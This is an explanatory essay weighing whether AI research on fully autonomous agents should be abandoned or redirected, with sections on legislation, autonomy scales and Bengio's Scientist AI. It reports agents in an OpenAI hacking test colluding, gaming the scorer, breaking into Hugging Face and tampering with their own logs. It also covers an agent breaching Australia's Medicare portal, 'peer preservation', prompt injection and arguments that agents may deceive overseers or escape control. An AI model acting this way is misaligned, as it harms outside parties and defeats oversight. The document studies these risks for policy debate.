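# Whether to Abandon or Redirect AI Research That Offers Little Benefit at High Risk

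## What abandoning or redirecting an AI research direction means

Lines of research in artificial intelligence (AI) compete for the same people, money and computing power. Some researchers argue that certain lines offer too little benefit for their risk, and that the people pursuing them should stop or move to safer work. Most of the dispute concerns AI agents, which are software systems that make and carry out multi-step plans toward a goal with some freedom from human direction. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms from giving such systems complete freedom. Among those who disagree, some expect useless agents to fail on their own, some expect profit to keep agents in development whatever critics write, and some think the benefits of agents already justify the risks.

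A research direction is a line of work with a shared technical aim, which people, money and computing power can enter or leave. Examples include building autonomous agents and generating video. A direction is larger than any product or grant within it, so a company can close a product and keep the research behind it. A laboratory can also leave a direction without reducing the overall activity in it, because rival laboratories continue the work.

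### Four responses to a bad direction

Abandoning a research direction means stopping work on it, whether by choice, through loss of funding or because of a law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed by Sanders and Casar in the United States Congress, would ban anyone from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". Its definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill's main test is what a system can do, so a sufficiently capable system that only answered questions could fall under the ban. Mitchell and colleagues object instead to the freedom a system has to act.

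Redirecting research means moving people, money and computing power from one direction to another. ARIA, a British public research funding agency, did this within Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It had earmarked £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised machine-learning systems with verifiable safety guarantees, but cancelled that part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. Danger was not part of his reasoning. ARIA moved the effort to a toolkit for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended.

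Slowing a research direction keeps its aim but delays reaching it. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories in 2023 to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The superintelligence bill includes both a ban and a pause, which would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A person who expects great things from a technology can still support a pause if the extra time would make it safer.

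The fourth response is to allow the research and restrict the products. This is roughly the European Union's approach. Recital 25 of the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as development work on a system before it reaches the market or enters service. The EU's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, follows the same approach. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides that the ban should not prevent developers from building the technical ability to generate or alter images. The ban stops them from marketing a system that is intended to make such sexual images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks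 adequate safeguards.

That works well where the harm begins with release, but less well for a system that could do damage inside its developer's own network. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reads the Act as not covering planning, training or experiments, and finds it somewhat uncertain whether the Act covers general-purpose models that a company deploys only internally.

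### What an AI agent is

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement to the 1970s and find that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent completes a user's tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and "temporal coherence" (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time).

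Mitchell and colleagues define agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the same action can have different results. They rank systems by autonomy alone, on a five-level scale. The levels differ in how much a model's output determines what the program does. The model is usually a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word). To see how the levels differ in practice, suppose an employee in Manchester has to meet a client in Milan on a Thursday morning.

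The *simple processor* is at the bottom of the scale. The employee asks how to get to Milan, and the model returns a few paragraphs about flights and hotels. The program only displays this text. The employee checks it, chooses, books and pays. A person controls everything, and an error, such as suggesting a flight that no longer runs, wastes a few minutes.

In a *router*, the model's output selects between paths that a developer has already written. The travel program might have one path for domestic trips and another for foreign trips, which also asks for a passport number. The model classifies Milan as foreign, so the program takes the second path. People control how each function works, and the system controls when it runs.

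In a *tool call*, the model also fills in the details. It selects the flight-search tool and enters the airports, Wednesday evening as the time and £250 as the maximum price. The system controls how the program performs the functions that people choose for it. Once the search returns its results, the employee decides what to do next.

In a *multi-step agent*, the model's output determines whether the program continues and which step comes next, without a person having to decide. For example, an agent might search for flights, find seats only on the last one, pick a hotel near the airport because of the late arrival, book both with the company card, add the meeting to the calendar and stop. The system chooses which functions to use, when and how, but only from those that people have given it. If the developer never supplied a function for cancelling a colleague's booking, the agent can't cancel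 one.

A *fully autonomous agent* writes new code and runs it. Suppose the travel program has no connection to the Italian railway. The agent could write a script that opens the railway's website, logs in as the employee and buys a ticket, even though nobody gave it that function. If the developer had built a £500 limit into the payment tool, the script would bypass it by sending the card number straight to the website. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, the system alone has control at this level.

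They draw the line here for security reasons. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that no developer foresaw. The authors accept *semi-autonomous* agents, which act for themselves within functions and limits that people set, as a better trade-off, but do not call them safe. They point out that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it without writing any new code.

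The scale has an ambiguity that matters more now than it did in 2025. Its table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, full autonomy, but the paper's text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". By 2026 plenty of agents routinely write and run code, and many of them could do it on a sealed machine with no access to anything else. A coding agent confined this way would be fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the text's. The text's definition is more sensible, because the danger Mitchell and colleagues describe is the loss of human control, and a sealed machine preserves a good deal of that control. A fully autonomous agent is therefore one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

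Autonomy is also separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a rival five-level scale, which ranks agents by the user's role, and treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can vary without changing the underlying model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations, arguing that they should consider what an agent can do, but not only that, when deciding how much autonomy to allow it. The same model could run all five versions of the travel program. Giving up full autonomy therefore does not require giving up powerful models, so it is a much smaller demand than the ban in the superintelligence bill.

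### The argument for abandonment

Reduced to its parts, the argument for dropping a direction has four premises:

1. The direction offers little benefit.
2. It carries a large risk.
3. The people, money and computing power would do more good elsewhere.
4. Stopping is feasible.

Mitchell and colleagues make the first two claims about fully autonomous agents, and their preference for semi-autonomous ones suggests a version of the third. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would put the effort into Scientist AI, a proposed system that estimates how probable explanations and outcomes are and pursues no goals of its own. Feasibility depends heavily on what rivals do. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Anthropic head Dario Amodei have said they would favour a pause or a slowdown if others joined in.

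Some people want a direction stopped without relying on all four premises. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". He endorses the bill even though he grants that the benefit might be enormous. For someone with his view, the case for a ban depends almost entirely on the second premise. The low-benefit argument is meant to be easier to accept, because people would have to give up less.

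But a critic who holds its first two premises needs to explain how agents can be both useless and dangerous. An agent that cannot book a trip to Milan seems unlikely to bring down a power grid. Doing great harm on purpose, or even by persistent accident, usually takes planning and recovery from errors, and the same abilities would make an assistant worth paying for.

One explanation is that a system can be capable but erratic. Its usefulness depends on its reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, while the damage it can do depends on what it can access during a bad run. The multi-step travel agent might handle nineteen trips well and on the twentieth email the client's confidential file to the hotel. Without checks, the file goes out, but checking all twenty trips would use up much of the time the agent saved. Part of the loss would also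 fall on the client, who never chose to use the agent and gained nothing from it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes real agents that sent email, ran commands on a computer and managed files without step-by-step direction, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. The study places them at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 3 requires an agent to notice when a task is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. This is evidence that some agents act independently without reliably recognising their limits, but it is harder to tell how common this is among agents in general.

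Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, gives a different explanation, which applies even to agents that do their work well. Language models do not clearly distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide instructions in a message that an agent will read. An assistant that sorts someone's email could then forward all of it to a stranger. The more a user delegates, the more damage a hijacked agent can do. Yet if the agent must ask permission before it acts, much of the benefit of automation disappears. Benefit and risk both come from the agent's power to act unsupervised, so limiting that power reduces both. Even with a very capable model, the benefit may be small after enough checking to make the agent safe. Lazar lists abandoning agents entirely as one option, but he does not conclude that they should be abandoned.

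Both explanations have limits. The point about erratic systems applies only to agents that are capable enough to act but too unreliable to leave unsupervised. Better reliability would undermine the first premise, and Lazar's objection would be much weaker if someone found a dependable defence against hidden instructions. A decision about research is also mostly a decision about future systems, which might bring larger benefits as well as larger risks, so it is a mistake to weigh the small benefit of today's agents against the large risk of future ones. To justify abandoning the whole direction, a critic has to show that the benefit will stay small or that the risk will grow faster than the benefit.

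### Who can act on the conclusion

Researchers can refuse to work on a direction, and they can argue about which goals their field should pursue. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixation on "artificial general intelligence", a contested term for AI with broadly human-like abilities, makes it harder to choose good goals, and that researchers should pursue several specific ones. Employees can also lobby against their own industry, as Cerón Uribe did. A researcher who leaves removes one person's labour, which an employer with enough money can usually replace.

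Companies control more, including computing power. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, its app for making short AI videos. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45 percent, and it was using a lot of computing power during a shortage, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI kept the research team and reassigned it to simulating the physical world for robotics. The company abandoned a product and redirected the research, both for commercial reasons.

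Funders can withhold money or attach conditions to it. Public funders can move quickly when a few people have the authority. At ARIA, Dalrymple remarked that he would probably select none of the applicants for the £18 million. The agency's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop the process at once, and the chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA later dropped a second planned funding call in the same programme but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. Private investors have similar power over a company that needs their capital, but the company's choices can also affect the investment. OpenAI's decision on Sora ended a deal under which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion.

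Only legislators can bind people who disagree, so only they could end a research direction across a whole country, but they need a majority to do it. Cappelletti considers the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even if it passed, American law would not stop work in other countries, so Sanders and Casar would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls.

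## The case for abandoning fully autonomous agents

Four employees of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in 2025. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That break-in and a breach of an Australian government website gave critics of agents real events to cite, whereas the 2025 paper had relied mostly on predicted harms.

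### The argument from values

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might bring, drawing on industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They identified values that recurred in the case for agents, such as efficiency, then listed the values for which the literature described a benefit, a risk or both. Finally, they examined what happens to each value as a system moves up their five-level scale of autonomy.

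The list has 14 values, each marked with one or two of three patterns. An *inherent* risk comes from the underlying model, so it exists at every level of autonomy. In a *countervailing* relationship, more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk. An *amplified* risk is an existing weakness that more autonomy makes worse. Every value has either a countervailing relationship or an amplified risk, and half also carry an inherent risk.

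| Effect of more autonomy | Values | Values in this row that also carry an inherent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified risk | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Countervailing benefit and risk | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability | Equity, sustainability |

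Humanlikeness is an example of an inherent risk. A model that writes like a person can make users emotionally dependent on it or lead them to trust it too much. Even a chatbot at the bottom of the scale, which only displays text, can do this. Taking away an agent's access to email would not remove the risk, because the risk comes from how the model writes.

Greater autonomy can both save time and waste it. An agent that sorts a person's documents could save them a day of work, and the more steps it handles alone, the more time it saves. But if it misreads the first folder and files everything else accordingly, the person has to discover the mistake, work out how far it spread and undo it. The paper concludes that the net effect depends on the system's accuracy and how much control people keep over it.

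Safety is the value that worries them most, and they mark its risk as amplified. Actions that are harmless individually can do damage in combination, and it is hard to foresee all the combinations. An agent that can operate a computer as a person does can also delete files or use a stored credit card without setting off any alarm, because the activity looks like the user's own. People set guardrails around the actions they have thought of, but a more autonomous agent can create more processes that fall outside those guardrails.

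"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", though its appendix credits fully autonomous agents with "complete automation of complex processes". The conclusion makes more sense as a comparison with multi-step agents, the level below. These can already run an entire workflow, and full autonomy adds only the ability to go beyond the functions people have given them. When that would be useful, a developer can often write the missing function and keep the limits in place. If so, people give up a lot of control for a fairly small gain.

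### How well the argument holds up

The analysis is qualitative. It doesn't estimate how likely or how large any harm would be, or how to weigh the values against each other. So the nine amplified risks don't outweigh the five countervailing relationships just because there are more of them. One very large benefit could outweigh several small risks, or the reverse.

The labels also involve considerable judgement. Mitchell and colleagues write that when a system is accurate, more autonomy makes it more useful. That sounds like a countervailing relationship, yet they mark accuracy as an inherent and amplified risk. They also say flexibility can make users faster, but mark it only as amplified. If another researcher moved both values to the countervailing group, each group would have seven. That would remove the impression that risk clearly outpaces benefit, though it would not undermine the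 claim that risk rises with autonomy.

Their sources included a lot of marketing, which one would expect to exaggerate the benefits of agents, so the absence of a good case for full autonomy is some evidence that there isn't one. That evidence is weak, because the authors also complain that marketing materials generally fail to distinguish between levels of autonomy. A vendor who never separates full autonomy from the level below is unlikely to describe its particular benefits.

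Coding agents are a harder problem for the argument. The broader definition in the paper's table includes products that many software companies now use every day, and "no clear benefit" does not believably describe them. Under the narrower definition in the text, a well-confined coding agent is only semi-autonomous, so its benefits count in favour of the paper's preferred alternative. Many coding agents fall somewhere in between. They run on a programmer's own computer, with that person's passwords and internet connection, but ask permission before certain actions.

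"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" also cites a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the error. The incident is a good argument for having a person check before any irreversible action. It is a weaker argument against agents that write code, because the warning computers did not write code, and a company could require the same human check for an agent that does.

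The narrower definition makes the argument much more plausible, but the argument then depends on whether the limits on semi-autonomous agents hold. An agent that escapes the limits its developer set is fully autonomous in practice, even if it was designed to be semi-autonomous.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

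Some of the tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had included flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. They broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR believes that OpenAI never ran this check.

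Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many also worked on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. One agent coordinated much of the earlier cheating, sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

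According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not notice its own agents breaking into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it admitted this publicly a day later. It has since increased its monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning, and it is isolating models more strictly from the internet during testing.

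METR's investigation has some limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. These limits leave some doubt about the exact counts but little about the main facts, since OpenAI has accepted responsibility for the attack.

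The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. Forlini reports that 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22 percent. OpenAI had also told these agents to hack, though not to hack this particular target. An assistant that books flights doesn't normally work under such conditions, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary agents would do something similar.

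### The Medicare breach

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was working on a more ordinary task, health research. In June 2026 it gained access to public and non-public data on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Because the task was ordinary, it is harder to dismiss the behaviour as something that only happens in hacking tests.

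The known damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He was angrier that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach, and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) describes officials as furious. Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. The breach might also have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). The government was slow too, according to emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

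Both incidents caused external harm, meaning damage to people other than the developer and its customers. Hugging Face and the Australian government had to investigate intrusions by agents they had not chosen to run. Neither came close to a catastrophe, but one of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the July attack "a major warning shot". The attack is evidence about what agents might do in worse circumstances, though people can reasonably disagree about how far to extrapolate from it.

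The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents across more than one company, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Nobody can turn that total into a rate without knowing how many times agents ran without incident.

### What critics want to stop

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of language models, argues in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) that current agents are like a car with defective brakes, which its manufacturer should take off the market until it can fix them. A report of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic had convinced him that the problem was not confined to OpenAI. He also quotes David Robinson, who had recently left the industry, as saying that its internal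 safety controls are "nowhere near what the world expects for a nuclear power facility".

In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus argues that what matters is whether people can control a model and whether it can roam the internet, not how "powerful" it is. His case doesn't rest on superintelligence, and in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he asks the public to stop using the technology but says he doesn't worry much about human extinction. This focus on control and internet access gives his proposal a clear target, but the car comparison is less helpful for deciding when the recall should end. Carmakers know what working brakes are, but there is no agreed test for whether an agent has been repaired. Marcus has long advocated independent scientific panels that would review AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs,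 and such a panel could set the test.

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, would outlaw only large groups of them. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that agents need a person supervising them, and that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at a time. He rejects the idea that agents could supervise one another, which researchers at Google DeepMind are counting on but describe as an unsolved problem. He acknowledges that his proposal would mean giving up some benefits of large groups. About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had drawn on the data of a researcher who was close to a solution, but the result is still a large benefit from the kind of group he would ban.

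A cap on the number of agents would also be difficult to define. In July, OpenAI ran a very large number of separate agents without meaning to create a swarm, and some of them found each other. A law that counted only deliberate teams would have missed them, but counting every agent running at the same time would shut down most large-scale testing and many ordinary products.

Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons and in any other system whose failure could injure or kill someone. She would lift it once developers can reliably predict when a model will make something up and have realistic places to test such systems. Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites a finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could plan successfully in only about 12 percent of attempts without much human help, and current models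 do far better.

Cummings's argument about supervision has held up better. Self-driving cars sometimes brake for objects that aren't there, and by her account this causes about twice as many crashes as failing to detect a real object. Companies deal with such errors by having people monitor the cars remotely, but Cummings argues that this won't work for a weapon because there is too little time. Operators who receive many false reports under pressure become overloaded and start to approve whatever the machine recommends. This is a problem for the companies and also for Mitchell and colleagues, whose preferred alternative keeps a person in control. That control may be nominal if the system is too fast to follow or if there are too many agents to watch.

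Cummings takes seriously the objection that such systems can't mature without exposure to real conditions. In response, she proposes test ranges, where developers could try out dangerous systems under control, and a national research programme on made-up outputs. Her moratorium would redirect research as well as restrict its use. The test ranges would have to keep the systems under control, though, and OpenAI's July experiment took place in what was supposed to be a controlled environment.

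Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the broadest and oldest of these demands in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They argued that developers should not be permitted to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects over a long period. Such an agent, they reasoned, looks for the plan that best achieves its goal, and people who might correct it or switch it off can get in the way. For a capable enough agent, the best plan may therefore include deceiving those people or escaping their control.

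Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger, because an agent that can recognise a test could behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. They therefore propose mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build these agents, so that regulators can act before one exists.

The July attack fits part of this argument. Agents pursuing a narrow goal tried to deceive the system that was scoring them and tampered with the evidence. But the test exposed the behaviour, even if OpenAI was slow to see it and an outside company suffered the damage. Testing can therefore reveal such tendencies in current agents, though it may not be safe. The proposal depends mainly on whether testing will still reveal them in more capable agents, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

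*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes a script to buy the ticket its user asked for would not qualify. Adewumi and colleagues do not object to autonomous AI in general, but they reject any time limit on their opposition to full autonomy because they think some of their reasons will never expire. Marcus and Cummings, by contrast, would both lift their restrictions once developers met certain conditions.

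The table applies the six proposals to the Hugging Face attack.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Would it have covered the agents in the July test? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing agents that write and run code beyond set limits | Only if limits that fail do not count as limits |
| Adewumi and colleagues | AI that develops its own objectives without human oversight | Unclear: OpenAI set the task, but the agents chose the attack |
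| Cohen and colleagues | Building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Only if regulators had judged the models capable enough |
| Marcus | Selling open-ended agents with internet access | No, because this was an internal test |
| Davenport | Running large swarms of agents | Only if the law counted agents that were meant to work separately |
| Cummings | Using generative AI in weapons and other life-critical systems | No |

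None of these proposals clearly covers the attack that critics cite most. The attack therefore supports them less directly than their supporters might think, though a rule can be worthwhile without preventing one particular event.

### Whether better safeguards would be enough

The obvious reply is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly and should run the next one better. OpenAI's account supports this. The models lacked the type of safeguards used in its public products. Its monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge, and the company admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These are ordinary failures of engineering and management, which other industries have dealt with by investigating accidents and changing their procedures, without giving up the technology.

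There are also alternatives to Davenport's cap on numbers. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety will depend on the environment agents share as well as on how each model behaves. The July attack fits this argument fairly well, because it grew worse once agents that should have been isolated could exchange messages. Developers could design the shared environment to prevent such contact, or at least to let them detect it. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own, which would let regulators restrict risky behaviour without banning a whole type of system.

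Critics can reasonably reply that a developer needs to know roughly what a model can do to set the right safeguards, and that the purpose of a test like ExploitGym is to find that out. Safeguards are therefore most likely to be wrong during the first trials of a new model. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports that Anthropic and Meta have had events similar to OpenAI's. Because several well-funded companies have failed to contain their agents, the problem is harder to blame on one careless team.

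NIST, the US standards agency, advises that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage those risks sufficiently (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). The advice is voluntary and does not specify who decides which risks are unacceptable. But a company that followed it would stop first and resume only when the safeguards worked. Many supporters of better safeguards would instead let the work continue while companies improve them. The incidents are most relevant to this disagreement, which is narrower than the one over whether to abandon agents or keep them.

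### Research and deployment

The Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in allowing research while restricting products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a ban on selling such a model would have made no difference. Research on agents can harm outsiders before any product exists, and a policy that permits this research needs some other way to contain it.

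That falls well short of showing that the research should end. A laboratory could study the same agents on machines with no outside connection and lose little scientifically. The case for requiring this is strong. An argument for abandoning the research would also have to show that laboratories can't achieve such isolation or won't pay for it, and one failure by a company with inadequate monitoring doesn't show either. The attack also doesn't show how agents behave after release. Products have more safeguards than prototypes, but they also have many more users, who give them tasks that no tester thought of.

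The incidents also weaken the claim that agents offer little benefit. Hundreds of agents divided up a complicated project, shared what they learned and broke into a well-known technology company. Those abilities are valuable even though the aim was worthless, and OpenAI got a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem from a group of agents several times larger. The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents are risky but rather poor evidence that they are useless. Mitchell and colleagues made a more promising comparison, which concerns only how much full autonomy adds to what a limited agent can do. It favours limited agents only if their limits hold, and the limits on OpenAI's agents failed in July 2026.

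## The case for redirecting effort to AI that does not act on its own

Limits on an AI agent have to work even though the agent may look for ways around them. Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award in 2018, would rather build powerful AI that has no goals to pursue, so that safety depends less on those limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could get many of AI's benefits from a system, called Scientist AI, that explains and predicts but does not act. The argument rests partly on the precautionary principle, the rule that a severe possible harm can justify restraint before anyone knows how likely it is. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

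### Understanding without goals

Developers usually train a language model to continue human writing, then reward it for answers that people or automated tests rate highly. Bengio and colleagues think each stage can produce goals that nobody chose. Human writing is full of people protecting themselves and trying to get their way, so a model that learns to imitate it may pick up the same drives. Rewarding a model for approval encourages it to tell people what they want to hear, which can mean flattery or deception.

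*AI Safety* (2026) gives "peer preservation" as a possible result of the first stage. Some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't seem to help with the user's task. Imitation of human loyalty would explain this behavior, but that explanation is still a hypothesis.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Each is a matter of degree, and the paper proposes making a system as intelligent as possible while keeping the other two low. Such a system could know a great deal about how epidemics spread without preferring one outcome to another, and it could influence an epidemic only through its answers.

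Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses. The first is helping human scientists, especially in fields such as healthcare. If two theories explain why a drug fails, for example, a researcher could ask the AI what each theory predicts for a dozen possible experiments and run the one where the predictions differ most. The second is checking actions that AI agents propose and blocking dangerous ones. The third is helping researchers build even more intelligent AI, which Bengio and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

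The claim about benefits is most convincing where the product is knowledge. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists without pursuing any goal. The claim is much weaker for actions, since someone who wants a flight booked gains little from an accurate forecast of what would happen if it were booked. Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much of AI's total benefit falls into each category, so their argument supports nothing stronger than "many of the benefits". Agents may even produce knowledge more easily, since a large group of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

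### How Scientist AI would reach an answer

The design starts with the training data. Suppose the data includes a 1950s advertisement stating that cigarettes are good for the throat. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. In the version LawZero published in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), software would first rewrite the advertisement as a statement that a tobacco company made this claim in a certain year. That statement is true even if the claim is false, and the system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts.

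A *world model* then proposes theories that could explain the records. If cigarettes damage the throat, that single fact helps to explain thousands of medical studies and patients' complaints. Each theory receives a weight according to Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ plausibility before seeing the data × probability of the data if the theory is true

The system rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An *inference machine* answers questions by working out what each theory implies and averaging the results:

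probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability of the answer if that theory is true)

Both parts therefore represent uncertainty. The world model assigns probability to several theories when the data are not enough to tell which is right, and the inference machine outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. A system that adopted only the best theory would often be overconfident.

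No computer can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate this calculation. In the 2026 design, a *Predictor* can estimate a probability in one quick step. For harder questions, an *Explainer* suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates each statement's probability and averages over several explanations. People can read the statements to see what the answer depends on.

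### Blocking an agent's action

*AI Safety* mentions an agent that proposes to install a software patch. To see how Scientist AI might judge such a proposal, suppose the patch would fix a security flaw in a hospital's appointment system. The hospital defines harm as a leak of patient records, or a failure lasting more than an hour, within the next week. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

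| Theory about the patch | Weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does only what the agent describes | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| It crashes the system when many patients log in at once | 8% | 20% | 1.60% |
| It opens a new route to patient records | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **2.89%** |

The hospital also needs to know the risk of doing nothing. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone exploits the existing flaw during the week. The safety rule in the 2026 design compares the *odds* of harm, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are about 0.0298 with the patch and 0.0050 without it, so installing the patch makes them roughly 5.9 times as high. If the hospital allows an action to double the odds at most, the guardrail blocks the patch. (The paper uses logarithms,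 so the same rule would be a threshold of 0.69, and the patch scores 1.78.)

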